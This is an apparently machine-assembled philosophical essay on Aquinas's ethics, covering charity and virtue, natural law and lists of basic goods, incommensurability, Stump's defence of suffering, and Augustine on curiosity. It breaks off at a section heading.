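Aquinas also says that if God were not our good, which he considers impossible, we would have no reason to love him. This seems to support his critics, and a follower of Scotus could take it as an admission that we love God for what we get. Thomists can answer that Aquinas is stating a condition of love, not its motive. For example, a person must have been able to hear to love the sound of a cello, but does not love it for the sake of their ears.

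The American philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff raises a different objection in *Justice: Rights and Wrongs* (2008). He argues that theories centered on the agent's happiness cannot explain why people have rights. A man who beats his servant wrongs him because of the servant's worth, regardless of how the beating affects the man's own life. The distinction between two kinds of love does not answer this objection, because it describes how a good person loves but does not explain why the servant has a claim on anyone.

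Aquinas can say that justice means giving other people what is theirs, and that neighbors deserve charity because they can share God's happiness. Both answers begin with the other person. But if a servant's worth is enough to explain why a man should not hit him, the explanation doesn't need the man's own happiness. Aquinas can accept this and still hold that people become happy by loving others for their own sake, which is not a selfish doctrine.

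### Can people without charity be virtuous?

Augustine said that virtues practiced without reference to God are really vices. Aquinas softens this view. He agrees that a miser's careful planning is counterfeit prudence, because its goal is not truly good. But he thinks someone who works for a real good, such as the welfare of the state, has a true virtue, which remains imperfect unless charity directs it to God. He says that many Gentiles had such virtues.

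An unbeliever who clothes the naked can therefore do something good. Aquinas thinks the act would be bad if the unbeliever did it to promote unbelief, but he does not assume that unbelievers usually act for that reason. They may act from their natural goodness, which sin has not completely destroyed. This is a more believable account of the unbeliever who sits up all night with a sick neighbor.

Aquinas still says that only infused virtues are virtues "simply", meaning without qualification. He compares a person who lacks charity to someone who is wrong about the first principles of a science. But someone who denied that a whole is greater than its part could not do geometry at all, whereas Aquinas admits that people without charity can act justly. They are more like travelers who have an accurate map of their own region but do not know what lies beyond it.

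Scholars disagree about how much to emphasize Aristotle's influence on Aquinas's ethics. *Infused virtue as virtue simply* cites Terence Irwin, McInerny and Anthony Kenny as examples of a largely Aristotelian reading, and Mark Jordan, John Inglis and Andrew Pinsent as scholars who stress the non-Aristotelian elements. Both readings have some support in the texts. Aquinas borrows Aristotle's account of how people acquire virtues, but says that virtues acquired this way are virtues only "in a restricted sense".

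In Aquinas's account, Christians can lack perfect virtue, and some people who were not Christians may have had it. He believed that Christians who commit a mortal sin lose charity and, with it, all their infused moral virtues. He thought that charity requires faith, but he allowed that some Gentiles before Christ had implicit faith because they trusted God to save people in whatever way he chose. He also held that nobody can be certain of having grace without a special revelation, so a Christian who considers her atheist colleague's honesty imperfect cannot be certain that her own is perfect.

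## Natural law and lists of basic goods

Aquinas thought people without faith could act justly, so they must be able to learn what is good without revelation. He explains this by natural law, the principles of right action that human reason can grasp by itself. He sets it out in *The Natural Law*, question 94 of the second part of the *Summa*. The second article, cited as I-II 94.2, is only a few paragraphs long. Modern Catholic philosophers have built a theory on it, treating it as a guide to basic goods, which are things that are worth seeking for their own sake and that make action intelligible.

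### From one principle to many goods

In his article on whether natural law contains one precept or many, Aquinas compares practical reason, which works out what to do, with theoretical reason, which works out what is true. Each starts from a principle that nobody can prove. Theoretical reason starts from the rule that one cannot affirm and deny the same thing at once, and practical reason from the rule that people should pursue good and avoid evil.

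Aquinas calls these principles self-evident, meaning that anyone who understands their terms can see that they are true. A self-evident truth may still not be obvious to everyone. Everyone can see that a whole is greater than its part, but only people who know what an angel is can see that an angel does not fill a space as a body does.

The first precept does not specify which things are good, so Aquinas explains that reason naturally recognizes as good whatever people are naturally inclined toward. He arranges these inclinations in three groups. Like everything that exists, people tend to preserve their existence, so natural law includes protecting human life. Like other animals, they are inclined to mate and raise young. Because they are rational, they are also inclined to know the truth about God and to live in society, so they should avoid ignorance and avoid offending the people they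 live with.

Aquinas expects people to disagree about the details of natural law. People should return what others have left with them, for example, but not to a man who will use it to attack their country. Passion or bad habits can also keep people from recognizing a rule. Aquinas cites Julius Caesar's report that the Germans once saw nothing wrong with banditry.

Grisez began the modern reading of this article in 1965 with *The First Principle of Practical Reason*. In his view, the first precept is not yet a moral command, since even a thief acts for something that seems good to him. *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends* (Grisez, Boyle and Finnis, 1987) explains that the precept rules out pointless action, such as collecting coupons for a shop that has closed, but not wicked action, such as successful embezzlement.

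### Finnis's seven goods

In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), Finnis lists seven basic goods: life, knowledge, aesthetic appreciation, play, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Practical reasonableness means using one's mind well in deciding how to live. Anyone can look for basic goods by asking why people do things. A woman may say she swims to get fit and wants to be fit to stay healthy, but she needs no further reason for wanting to be healthy.

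Finnis thinks these goods are self-evident, so he cannot prove them from anything more basic. He can still defend them by showing what goes wrong when someone denies them. Suppose a philosopher argues that knowledge has no value of its own. She wants her audience to accept this because it is true, and she evidently thinks the truth about knowledge is worth having, which contradicts her conclusion.

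Finnis's argument works against a philosopher who wants to settle the question for its own sake, but not against an aunt who tells her nephew that knowledge is only a means because she wants to stop him from spending ten years on a doctorate. She thinks this one truth is worth knowing because it will save him trouble, which is consistent with her claim. Finnis also cannot defend his whole list of basic goods this way, since people can deny the value of play without playing.

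Grisez and colleagues also appeal to anthropology. Researchers can ask how people in any culture stay alive, pass on knowledge and keep the peace, which suggests that all cultures start from the same basic concerns. But researchers can also ask how people in any culture compete for status, which Grisez and colleagues do not include in their list of basic goods.

### Three lists compared

Mark Murphy, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics*, collects several lists there, including one of his own.

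| Finnis (1980) | Grisez (1983) | Murphy (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Life and health | Life |
| Knowledge | Knowledge of truth | Knowledge |
| Aesthetic appreciation | Appreciation of beauty | Aesthetic experience |
| Play | Playful activities | Excellence in work and play |
| Friendship | Justice and friendship | Friendship and community |
| Practical reasonableness | Practical reasonableness; authenticity | Excellence in agency |
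| – | Self-integration | Inner peace |
| Religion | Religion | Religion |
| – | – | Happiness |

The lists mostly agree, though Finnis later added marriage to his. Murphy thinks some disagreement is natural, because people can know what is good without being able to state it precisely.

Pleasure is missing from all three lists, although it seems an obvious reason for doing things. Some natural law theorists follow Aristotle in saying that pleasure has no value apart from the activity a person enjoys. Chappell in 1995 and Jonathan Crowe in 2019 did include it. Some theorists say that being free of pain does not in itself fulfill anyone, and others say that people avoid pain for the sake of inner peace. Murphy points out that everyone thinks a person has a reason not to touch a hot stove, and that part of this reason is that it would hurt. Philosophers disagree only about how to explain that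 reason.

Inner peace does not fully explain why we have reason to avoid pain. A very calm woman might keep her composure while having a tooth pulled without an anesthetic, but she would still have had a good reason to ask for one.

Murphy's most unusual choice is to include happiness in his list of basic goods. Grisez and colleagues leave it out because they think perfect happiness would be a state in which people enjoyed all the basic goods, not a separate reason for acting. Murphy's list makes better sense if happiness means something narrower, such as succeeding in a reasonable plan of life. Someone could then have friends, health and knowledge but still lack happiness because the work she cares about most has failed.

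### No common unit

Finnis and Grisez say that the basic goods are incommensurable, meaning that people have no common unit for comparing friendship with knowledge. If both were valuable only because they produced some third thing, people could compare them by how much of it each produced. But then the third thing would be the basic good, and friendship and knowledge would be means to it.

Grisez and colleagues separately claim that two particular options can serve the same purpose and still each offer some good that the other lacks. A family may want a vacation at the beach or in the mountains for the same reason, to rest and enjoy one another's company, but neither vacation offers everything good about the other plus more.

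Incommensurability makes it hard to combine several goods into one well-being score. Suppose Clara has many close friends but reads little, while Tom is an expert on mosses who sees few people. Judges rate each of them out of 10 for friendship and knowledge, then combine the ratings in two ways.

| | Friendship | Knowledge | Score if friendship counts 60% | Score if knowledge counts 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
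| Clara | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Tom | 5 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.4 |

Both weightings are reasonable, but Clara's life comes out better on one and Tom's on the other. Weighting the two goods equally puts Tom ahead by 7.0 to 6.5, but this isn't neutral, because Clara would lead by 5.5 to 4.75 if a stricter judge halved both knowledge ratings. A statistician who ranks countries by well-being, or a developer who gives an AI system one benchmark score for several goods, also has to choose how to rate and weight them.

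A combined score can still be informative. If Sam rates 4 for friendship and 3 for knowledge, he comes last under any weighting, because he trails both Clara and Tom on both goods. The score is least reliable when each person leads on a different good, and reporting the ratings separately is then more honest.

The example does not prove that the goods are incommensurable. A critic could say that correct weights exist but we do not know them. Finnis would ask what could make a weight correct if friendship and knowledge do not serve some further good. This is a strong reply, but people can sometimes compare things without a common unit. Hardly anyone would give up a lifelong friend to learn how many bricks are in a wall. Finnis can call that exchange unreasonable without measuring anything, but it is then hard to deny that the friendship is worth more than the fact.

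Aquinas ranked contemplation above other activities. Finnis thinks this ranking is less firm than it looks, since Aquinas also considered the moral virtues nobler than the intellectual ones in relation to action, partly because people can misuse their learning but not their justice. Finnis concludes that there is no single point of view from which knowledge is the highest good in every respect. He uses Aquinas's remarks fairly, though Aquinas drew the opposite conclusion about happiness.

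### How people can still choose well

Grisez and colleagues argue that even if no basic good outranks the others, people are not free to do whatever they like. They rank basic goods above things that are only means, such as money, and say that people should choose only what is compatible with wanting "integral human fulfillment", an ideal in which everyone shares in all the basic goods. Nobody can bring this about by effort, so it serves as a standard for judging choices rather than a project to complete.

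More specific rules follow from this standard, such as those requiring fairness and forbidding revenge. In one of their examples, a reader finds a new novel on a library's reserve shelf, throws away the attached waiting list and takes the book home. Reading the novel is a real good, but the reader acts badly by ignoring other people's interest in the same good. We can see this without measuring literature against friendship.

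Commitments also guide choice. Tom may spend his evenings studying mosses, but not if he has promised to look after his sick brother. The promise settles what he should do, though it doesn't make knowledge less valuable. Likewise, parents must organize much of their lives around their children.

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Murphy doubts that Grisez has justified his main principle. Grisez says that a first principle of morality must direct people toward a complete human community, and Murphy asks why we should assume this in advance. Someone who wanted only knowledge for himself would recognize one of the goods on the list, and he would need a further reason to care whether others had it. Grisez and colleagues answer that "knowledge is good" does not mention anyone in particular, so it gives people a reason to promote other people's knowledge as well as their own. Their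 answer shows that such a person could care about others without establishing that he must.

In 1980 Finnis used incommensurability to defend a strict rule against intentionally destroying any instance of a basic good. As an earlier version of Murphy's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (2002) explains, killing one person to save others would make sense only if the lives saved were worth more than the life destroyed, and Finnis thinks no such comparison is possible. But people often give up one good for another without thinking it worth less. A woman who misses a concert to visit a friend need not believe that friendship is worth more than music. Finnis could correctly reply that missing a concert is different from destroying something, but then the rule rests more on that difference than on incommensurability.

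### Do we need a theory of human nature?

Aristotle thought that what is good for a living thing depends on its nature, so that what is good for an oak differs from what is good for a dog. Murphy calls the view that people can learn what is good for them by studying human nature "derivationism". On the rival view, "inclinationism", people find themselves pursuing friendship or knowledge, reflect on this, and see directly that these things are good.

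Finnis and Grisez accept that human nature makes certain things good for people, but they deny that anyone can deduce what people ought to do from facts about that nature. *Natural law in Aquinas and Suarez* (Coyle, 2017) quotes Finnis's claim that Aquinas's first precepts "make no reference at all to human nature but only to human good". Finnis contrasts Aquinas with Suárez, who he thinks tried to work out right and wrong from what suits human nature. Coyle considers the contrast misleading and places Suárez much closer to Aquinas.

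Inclinationism explains how people who have never studied philosophy can know that friendship is good. It has more difficulty explaining why power and prestige, which people also pursue eagerly, are not basic goods. Aquinas saw a version of this problem, and in article 4 of question 94 he says that reason should direct all our inclinations. But to decide which inclinations reveal a basic good, reason needs some standard besides the inclinations themselves.

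A theory of human nature might supply a standard for what belongs on the list of basic goods, but someone would have to explain why developing one human ability is good while developing another, such as a talent for deceiving people, is not. Murphy suggests using both a theory of human nature and judgments about what is self-evidently good, so that each can correct the other. This seems right. A child can know that friendship is good without any theory, but philosophers who disagree about whether pleasure or marriage belongs on the list cannot settle the matter by reporting what seems self-evident to them.

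### Does Finnis sideline virtue?

Aquinas says that earthly happiness consists mainly in virtuous activity, yet Finnis's list of basic goods includes life and play but not courage or justice. Coyle (2017) argues in *Natural Law and Goodness in Thomistic Ethics* that Finnis has reversed Aquinas's priorities. He finds only one sentence about the virtues in *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, and it describes them as ways of pursuing the basic goods. Coyle reads Aquinas as holding that virtue is the principal human good and that goods such as health serve it.

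Coyle also thinks modern readers have made too much of I-II 94.2. Aquinas had already discussed happiness, action, the emotions and the virtues at length before writing it, so it would be strange for him to put the foundation of his ethics in a later discussion of law. Coyle suggests that Aquinas was answering a standard question of his day, how many natural laws there are, and that his answer reconciled Stoic, Roman, biblical and Aristotelian ideas.

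Grisez and colleagues reply that people need principles to tell real virtues from traits that their society happens to admire. Free Athenians, for example, could consider themselves just while owning slaves. Finnis gives virtue a larger role in his 1985 lecture. He says that acting virtuously is a further good, which consists in realizing the other goods reasonably.

Coyle's criticism therefore fits the 1980 book better than the lecture. Virtue also cannot be the only basic good, because a generous man needs something worth giving. He gives away food because it keeps people alive, which would be pointless if life were not good. But Aquinas and Finnis would still disagree about a man who loses his health and bears it well. Aquinas would say that he has kept the principal part of his happiness. Finnis would have to add that he has lost a basic good, and that his patience does not replace it.

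### Is religion one good among several?

For Grisez and colleagues, religion means harmony with whatever "more-than-human source of meaning and value" there may be. They define it this broadly because people in many cultures seek such harmony, including some who do not believe in a personal God. They hold that religion, as a basic good, is neither better nor worse than friendship or knowledge. They also think a religious commitment should organize a person's whole life, because nothing else can unite all the person's purposes.

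In his encyclopedia entry, Murphy asks whether religion is a separate good or just friendship with God, and whether religion would be good for anyone if God did not exist. An atheist could agree that prayer brings calm and companionship, but these belong to the goods of inner peace and friendship. If God does not exist, believers have nothing to be in harmony with, and they are like Daniel, who enjoyed a friendship that did not exist.

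Aquinas held that God is the last end, so he could not treat religion as just one item on a list of basic goods. Grisez and colleagues deny that God is the ultimate reason for human action. They argue that a thing can be fulfilled only by what suits its nature, and that God's goodness fulfills God's nature. They conclude that human hearts, by nature alone, "are not made for God; rather they are made for human fulfillment". They accept that people can see God in heaven, but only because God gives them a share in his own nature.

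This is almost the opposite of Augustine's sentence about the restless heart, and the argument for it is weak. Aquinas says that people are fulfilled by knowing and loving God, which are human activities, not that God's goodness becomes a human quality. Similarly, someone can enjoy a mountain without becoming one.

Finnis set out to develop a theory of natural law that did not depend on God's existence, and Di Blasi makes the broader complaint that Finnis and Grisez never found a consistent role for God afterward. Di Blasi blames their view of nature, which he thinks is closer to Hume's and Kant's than to Aquinas's. Still, Finnis's approach lets unbelievers and Christians discuss ethics without first settling whether God exists. It becomes a problem only if Finnis also claims to have described the whole human good.

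### Grisez's kingdom and the Thomist replies

Grisez later applied the idea of several basic goods to his account of heaven, in which the last end is God's kingdom and not God alone. He expects people's fulfillment there to keep increasing forever.

One of Grisez's arguments concerns the resurrection. Catholics believe that the blessed can see God before they have their bodies back, and that the damned will rise too, so a person can have either the vision of God or a risen body without the other. Christians hope for both, and neither is a means to the other. Grisez concludes that Christians ultimately want something besides God, since a risen body is a created thing.

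Grisez also thinks Aquinas contradicts himself when he says that friends and a risen body improve a happiness that is already perfect. *Distinguishing Desire and Parts of Happiness* defends Aquinas by distinguishing essential from accidental perfection. The happiness of the blessed can be complete in its essence and still gain something extra, just as a correct proof can be printed more clearly without becoming a better proof. This removes the contradiction if "perfect" means complete in essence. But Aquinas also says that perfect happiness leaves nothing to desire, while souls in heaven still want their bodies back. The paper therefore also distinguishes two types of desire, and its defense succeeds only if the wish for a body is of a type that perfect happiness can leave unsatisfied.

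In reply to an earlier version of Grisez's case, MacDonald said that everybody seeks one general end, a life complete in goodness, and can look for it in several concrete things at once. Grisez answers that Aquinas must mean something more definite, because the same article discusses gluttons who make a god of their belly. He is right about the article, but he also came to accept that Aquinas could explain most of his counterexamples, including that of a politician who lives for both power and sex, by treating what each person wants as one set of goods. The kingdom that Grisez proposes as the last end is also a set of goods. He and Aquinas therefore agree that people should have one last end, but disagree about whether anything created belongs in it.

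Grisez also argues that people who have never heard of the true God cannot make God their last end, just as hunters can aim only at what they see or think they see. Yet the Second Vatican Council taught that such people can be saved. A hunter can, however, aim at a shape in the trees without knowing it is a deer, and a Thomist could say that someone who sincerely seeks the complete good is seeking God in the same way.

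Finnis, whose view is close to Grisez's, finds some support for this view in Aquinas, who sometimes describes the good of the blessed as the common good of a heavenly city. The kingdom is also closer to what many Christians hope for, since they expect to see their families again as well as God. But if happiness lies in the kingdom, each person's happiness depends partly on who else is there. Aquinas avoided this problem by holding that a soul alone with God would be happy.

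## Suffering and self-giving love

Aquinas thought that a man who loses his health and bears the loss well keeps the principal part of his happiness. Some Christians have gone further and treated suffering as a mark of God's favor. In *Suffering and Flourishing*, the philosopher Eleonore Stump quotes John Chrysostom's remark that to suffer is "the privilege of those especially dear to God". This view is hard to reconcile with the view that perfect beatitude excludes every evil. If suffering is an evil absent from heaven, it is not obvious how a life full of it could be good.

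### Four claims about suffering

People who say that suffering has value may mean any of four things:

1. Suffering can teach. An illness may show a man how much he depends on people he used to ignore.
2. A person can bear suffering for someone else, as a father does when he works nights to pay for his daughter's treatment.
3. A Christian can join her suffering to Christ's, so that God uses it to help save other people.
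4. Suffering is good in itself.

Mainstream theologians accept the first three claims and reject the last. Stump thinks that only a disturbed or wicked person would prize suffering for its own sake. If pain were good in itself, a dentist who gave an anesthetic would be taking something valuable from the patient. If it is good only because of what someone learns from it or does with it, people have good reason to relieve it.

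Aquinas did not, however, consider pain an unqualified evil (Tabaczek 2024). In the *Summa* he says that once something bad has happened, it is good to be sad about it, because a person who felt nothing would either not have noticed or not have cared. A widow who grieves is in a better state than one who feels nothing, but she would be better off still if her husband had lived, so her grief is good only given her loss.

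### Aquinas on Job

In the Bible, Job is a just and wealthy man who loses his property, his ten children and his health. Three friends tell him he must have done something wrong. He insists that he has not and demands an answer from God, who rebukes the friends. Aquinas, in *The [Literal] Commentary*, reads the Book of Job as a debate about whether God governs human affairs, since the affliction of a just man seems to be the best evidence that God does not.

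Job's friends reason that because God is just, he rewards the good and punishes the wicked, so Job's suffering must be a punishment. Aquinas thinks they wrongly assume that God does this in the present life. Living Bulwark's *An Essay on Aquinas’ Literal Exposition on Job, Part 1* explains that for Aquinas, God leads each person through this life toward another, where he rewards and punishes justly. Aquinas compares earthly life to a military campaign, in which a general does not keep his best soldiers out of danger. Job's losses are therefore not evidence of his guilt.

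Job's losses may not show that he is unhappy. *A Remark on Human Suffering and Providence* (2022) reports Stump's observation that Aquinas denied that happiness consists in wealth, health or honor, so Job could lose all three without losing his happiness. This is correct, but Aquinas also thought that happiness on earth needs the support of health and friends. In his commentary on the passage where Job curses the day he was born, Aquinas sides with Aristotle's followers against the Stoics and says that wise people do feel sorrow, though reason keeps it within bounds.

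Aquinas's reading depends on a hope of resurrection that many modern scholars do not find in the Book of Job. The ending is also somewhat difficult to fit with his reading, because God doubles Job's property in this life. And even if God will do justice later, that does not explain why he allows innocent people to suffer now.

### Stump's defense

Aquinas's explanation is that suffering can be medicine for the soul. Stump develops this idea in her book *Wandering in Darkness* (2010), in reply to philosophers such as William Rowe, who argued that no good reason could justify God in allowing all the suffering we see. She offers a "defense", which describes a world much like ours in which God has a good reason to allow suffering, without claiming that our world is like that. In a 2012 article with the same main title, she calls her account a "conditional theodicy", meaning that if Aquinas was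 right about the world, the reasons she describes are God's actual reasons.

*Wandering in Darkness* sets two strict conditions, which Draper explains in a review of the book. The benefit must go to the person who suffers. If that person has not consented in any way, the suffering must protect them from something worse, not merely bring them something extra. By the same standard, a surgeon may operate on an unconscious man to save his life but not to improve his looks.

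Draper divides the argument itself into four steps:

1. God loves each person and so wants to be united with her. This union is the best thing that could happen to her, and losing it forever would be the worst.
2. She cannot be close to anyone while she is divided against herself. Since she has some grasp of right and wrong, she can never be wholehearted about evil, so she can become whole only by willing the good.
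3. She cannot do this alone, and God cannot do it for her without replacing her will with his own. But if she stops resisting, God can give her the desire to have a good will, and her other desires can gradually come into line with it.
4. Suffering is the best means God has of helping her to stop resisting and then to grow.

The third step resembles Augustine's account of his divided will in Milan. Stump supports the fourth by saying that suffering shows people they are not self-sufficient, which makes them more ready to accept help from God or anyone else but does not force them to.

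In *The problem of suffering*, Stump (2018) explains that people suffer when they cannot flourish, but also when they lose what they have set their hearts on. She thinks Aquinas overlooked this second kind of suffering. Her example is Victor Klemperer, a scholar who wanted to write a great book on French literature. The Nazis made that impossible, but the diary he kept under their rule became famous after his death. Stump thinks God can give people their heart's desire in a changed form like this.

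McNaughton (2012), in *From Darkness into Light?*, asks about a parent whose child permanently rejects both her and God. She wants the child to love her freely, which not even God can bring about by himself. Stump suggested to McNaughton that the parent's love would become a desire for the child's welfare, but he answers that this desire would be disappointed too. His objection is strong against anyone who believes, as Aquinas did, that some people never reach heaven.

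McNaughton also notices that the reasoning is circular. Union with God would be worth the suffering only if God is good, but the suffering is what makes an agnostic doubt that he is. McNaughton thinks she might escape the circle if she met God and found him trustworthy, as Job did. That would help her, but not an agnostic without such an experience.

The step from union to suffering is the weakest part of the defense. Draper points out that an omnipotent God could have achieved the same end by gentler means. Englewood Review of Books' *Eleonore Stump* quotes Stump's claim that all suffering is medicinal, but Draper doubts that bumping his shin on a coffee table helps him grow spiritually. Stump can reply that the benefits are often hidden, since people can know God's general reason for allowing suffering without knowing why a particular person suffers. This reply makes the defense hard to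 refute, but it does not make it likely, just as a defense lawyer's account of how the victim died can be consistent and still leave the jury with good reason to convict.

### Infants and people whom suffering destroys

Stump limits her defense to adults with their full mental capacities, which leaves out children, mentally disabled adults and animals. An infant with a painful, fatal disease has never resisted God, so it has no resistance to give up. Stump says that God may have other reasons for allowing other kinds of suffering. Draper replies that a famine hurts people and animals at the same time and in much the same way, so it would be odd if God had unrelated reasons for allowing the two kinds of suffering. His argument applies equally well to infants and adults in the same famine.

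A Christian may hope that God compensates the infant after death. But compensation does not satisfy Stump's conditions, which require the suffering to protect the infant from something worse. Catholics also believe that baptized infants who die will see God, so years of painful growth cannot be necessary for everyone. Stump could answer that adults have formed habits of refusing God and infants have not. That would explain why adults need to suffer, but it leaves no reason for the infant's pain.

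Stump acknowledges that suffering destroys some adults instead of helping them thrive. Since she thinks people are free to accept or refuse God's help, she claims only that suffering gives them an opportunity. But trauma can damage a person's ability to trust anyone, and an opportunity is no use to someone who can't take it. Stump also sets aside people whose trauma has a religious source, which may leave them unable to turn to God. Draper adds that if God were using suffering to win people over, we would not expect anyone to die young before it had worked.

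The defense is therefore most plausible for adults who can still respond to what happens to them. Psychologists have found that some people grow after trauma, and many believers say they came closer to God through an illness. Stump describes what God might be doing in their lives, but she does not explain why he allows other suffering.

### Joining one's suffering to Christ's

Pope John Paul II (1984) wrote *Salvifici Doloris*, a letter on the Christian meaning of suffering, after a gunman shot and nearly killed him in 1981. He argues that nobody can fully explain suffering. Like Aquinas, he thinks of evil as the lack of a good, and he says people suffer when they are cut off from a good, especially one they ought to have. He takes Job as proof that suffering is not always a punishment. He accepts that God may correct people through suffering, but he does not think this answers Job's question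 about why he was suffering.

In John Paul II's view, Christ answers the question of why people suffer by suffering too, innocently and by choice. Christ says "Follow me!" rather than giving abstract reasons, and people find meaning in their pain gradually, as they share in his. John Paul II relies on Paul's remark that he completed in his own body "what is lacking in Christ's afflictions", which is strange because Christians believe that nothing was lacking. John Paul II explains that Christ saved the world completely but left his work open to the love that other people express in their suffering.

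John Paul II writes best about people who feel useless because they need constant care. He tells them that they do something for others that nobody else can do when they offer their suffering with Christ's. This fits a theory in which happiness is an activity. Aquinas admitted that illness prevents many good actions, and John Paul II describes one that a bedridden woman can still perform. An unbeliever can see why she would find this comforting but has no reason to think that her suffering helps anyone.

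He calls suffering "something good, before which the Church bows down in reverence", but soon adds that it is in itself an experience of evil. The two statements are consistent if the first is about suffering that someone has joined to Christ's, because the good is then in the person's love.

John Paul II also says that suffering is present in the world "in order to release love". If this were God's reason for allowing it, God would be using some people's pain to improve other people's characters, which Stump's conditions rule out. The statement is easier to accept as a claim about how people should respond to suffering. John Paul II discusses the Good Samaritan, who stops to help a man whom robbers have left half dead, and says that the Gospel is "the negation of passivity in the face of suffering".

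### Finding oneself through a gift

The Samaritan gives the injured man his time, his money and, according to John Paul II, himself. The pope quotes paragraph 24 of *Gaudium et Spes*, a document of the Second Vatican Council, which teaches that people cannot fully find themselves "except through a sincere gift" of themselves.

The Polish friar Maximilian Kolbe is a famous example. In the summer of 1941, after a prisoner disappeared from Auschwitz, the SS chose ten others to starve to death. One of them, Franciszek Gajowniczek, cried out for his wife and children. Kolbe offered to take his place, and the officer in charge agreed. About two weeks later Kolbe was still alive, and the guards killed him with an injection. Gajowniczek lived until 1995.

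If people are fulfilled by knowing and loving, then Kolbe "found himself" in the sense that he did in that moment what human beings are for, not in the sense that he learned something about his personality. He was not using Gajowniczek to fulfill himself, because he wanted Gajowniczek to live.

The good in Kolbe's act lay in his love and in the life he saved. If the officer had sent both men back to their barracks, Kolbe's offer would have been just as generous, and nobody would say he had missed out on any good by not starving. A man who starved himself for no one's benefit would not be giving himself to anybody.

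It is harder to say whether Kolbe was happy. Aquinas could say that Kolbe kept the main part of earthly happiness, lost the rest and received perfect happiness after death. An unbeliever who admires Kolbe just as much may think that he gave up his own good for another man's. *Gaudium et Spes* rules out that description, but a reader needs some reason besides admiration for Kolbe to accept its view.

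### Flourishing through limits

Stump relies heavily on admiration too. Her main example is Harriet Tubman, who escaped slavery and went back repeatedly to free others. A slave master's abuse had left Tubman with a head wound and lasting neurological problems. Stump distinguishes the thriving of the body, the mind and the whole person, and thinks Tubman thrived as a whole person to an extraordinary degree. She adds that great thriving of this kind seems to occur largely among people who have suffered greatly.

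Stump's examples are not a fair sample, because people broken by slavery rarely have biographers. Tubman could also be great and still have had a childhood that nobody should wish on a child. Stump would agree, since she denies that her view excuses anyone who causes suffering.

Pope Leo XIV makes a more cautious claim in paragraphs 118–122 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, a May 2026 encyclical that also sets out his teaching on AI. He says that people often flourish through their limits, and that it is still right to relieve suffering. "Often" leaves room for people whom suffering destroys. Limits also differ from suffering. For example, nobody can be close to everyone, and having to choose a few friends is part of what makes friendship possible.

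Disability shows why the difference matters. Stump discusses Harriet McBryde Johnson, a disability rights lawyer who had to prop herself on her elbows to sit upright, and who debated the philosopher Peter Singer with wit and courtesy. Stump thinks living with an impairment helped make her so generous to opponents. Some of the hardship in such a life comes from prejudice and from buildings without wheelchair access, and other people can change both. Leo's two points are therefore compatible, and a doctor can treat a patient's pain without thinking it made her life worth less.

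### Does praise of suffering keep people in abuse?

Feminist theologians have argued that these ideas do serious harm. In "For God So Loved the World?" (1989), Joanne Carlson Brown and Rebecca Parker wrote that Christians who admire Christ for suffering without resistance teach abused women to do the same. A woman whose husband beats her may conclude that a good wife bears it and that her patience might save him. In *Sisters in the Wilderness* (1993), Delores Williams argued that Black women in America had been forced since slavery to bear burdens for others, so praising Christ for suffering in other people's place could make these women's exploitation look holy.

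Liberation theologians, who read the Bible from the side of the poor, make a similar political complaint. In *On Job* (1987), Gustavo Gutiérrez says the doctrine of Job's friends suits the rich because it lets them treat their wealth as a reward and poverty as a punishment. Augustine's advice that slaves should serve willingly shows that the danger is real.

The ideal of giving oneself is open to the same objection. Valerie Saiving argued in 1960 that theologians who treated pride as the basic sin had men in mind, and that women were more often tempted to have too little sense of self. Self-giving will not help a girl find herself if she has already learned that her wishes do not matter.

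Defenders can point out that neither John Paul II nor Stump recommends passivity. Stump acknowledges the "dreadful misuses" of her view and says that passivity in the face of suffering can have something pathological about it. She notes that Job protested furiously and that God said Job had spoken rightly.

Kolbe chose to suffer and saved a man's life by it, whereas the beaten wife did not choose her suffering and saves nobody by staying. Charity also gives her a reason to leave, since loving her husband means wanting what is good for him, and it is not good for him to go on beating her. She can forgive him from a safe distance and still report him to the police.

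This answers the charge that redemptive suffering requires victims to stay with their abusers, but Brown and Parker also reject the belief that Christ's suffering saved anyone. Aquinas could reply that Christ's love pleased God, not his pain, and that the people who killed him did wrong. John Paul II does not always separate love from pain. He writes that suffering, "more than anything else", clears the way for grace, and a woman who believes this has a reason to stay. If love is what saves, she loses nothing by leaving. Pastors who teach people to offer up their suffering should first tell them that offering up an incurable illness is different from offering up a beating they could escape.

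## Curiosity, sloth and diversion, from Augustine to the attention economy

People look for distraction even when they are healthy and have little to complain about, and Christian writers tried to explain why long before smartphones existed. The question mattered to them because happiness on earth, as Aquinas describes it, lies in contemplation and virtuous action, and both take attention. Augustine and Aquinas blamed *curiositas*, a disordered appetite for knowledge. Monks in the Egyptian desert blamed acedia, or sloth, which Aquinas later defined as sorrow at the good of friendship with God. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, thought people wanted diversion so that they would not have to think about themselves.

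### The lust of the eyes

In Book X of the *Confessions*, Augustine separates curiosity from the love of pleasure. People who want pleasure look for things that are beautiful, melodious, fragrant or soft. Curious people will also seek out the opposite, just to find out what it is like. He says nobody enjoys the sight of a mangled corpse, but people flock to see one nearby and turn pale. He calls this craving "the lust of the eyes", a phrase from the First Letter of John, though it works through all the senses. We use "see" for the other senses too, as in "see how it tastes".

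Augustine admits to the fault himself. He no longer goes to the circus to watch a dog chase a hare, but if he rides past such a chase in the country, it may distract him from a serious thought. At home he finds himself watching a lizard catch flies or a spider trap them. He listens to idle stories out of politeness at first, and then because he wants to hear them. Thoughts of such things come back and interrupt his prayers. Watching these animals does lead him to praise their creator, but he says this is not why he started watching.

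Torchia's *Restless Mind* (2013) traces how Augustine came to group curiosity with pride and bodily pleasure as one of three basic vices. Augustine describes the serious harm curiosity did to his friend Alypius, a law student in Rome who hated gladiatorial games. When some fellow students dragged him to the amphitheater, Alypius told them they could take his body there but could not make him look. He kept his eyes shut until a fighter fell and the crowd roared. Then he opened them, sure that he could despise whatever he saw. Augustine says Alypius drank in the savagery without knowing it. He was soon shouting with everyone else, and he left wanting to come back and bring others.

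Alypius opened his eyes because he wanted to know what had happened. He expected to be disgusted, so a desire for pleasure does not explain why he looked. Augustine thinks Alypius's mistake was to rely on his own strength and not on God. An unbeliever can still see that Alypius was overconfident, and that he had guarded his eyes but not his ears.

### How wanting to know can go wrong

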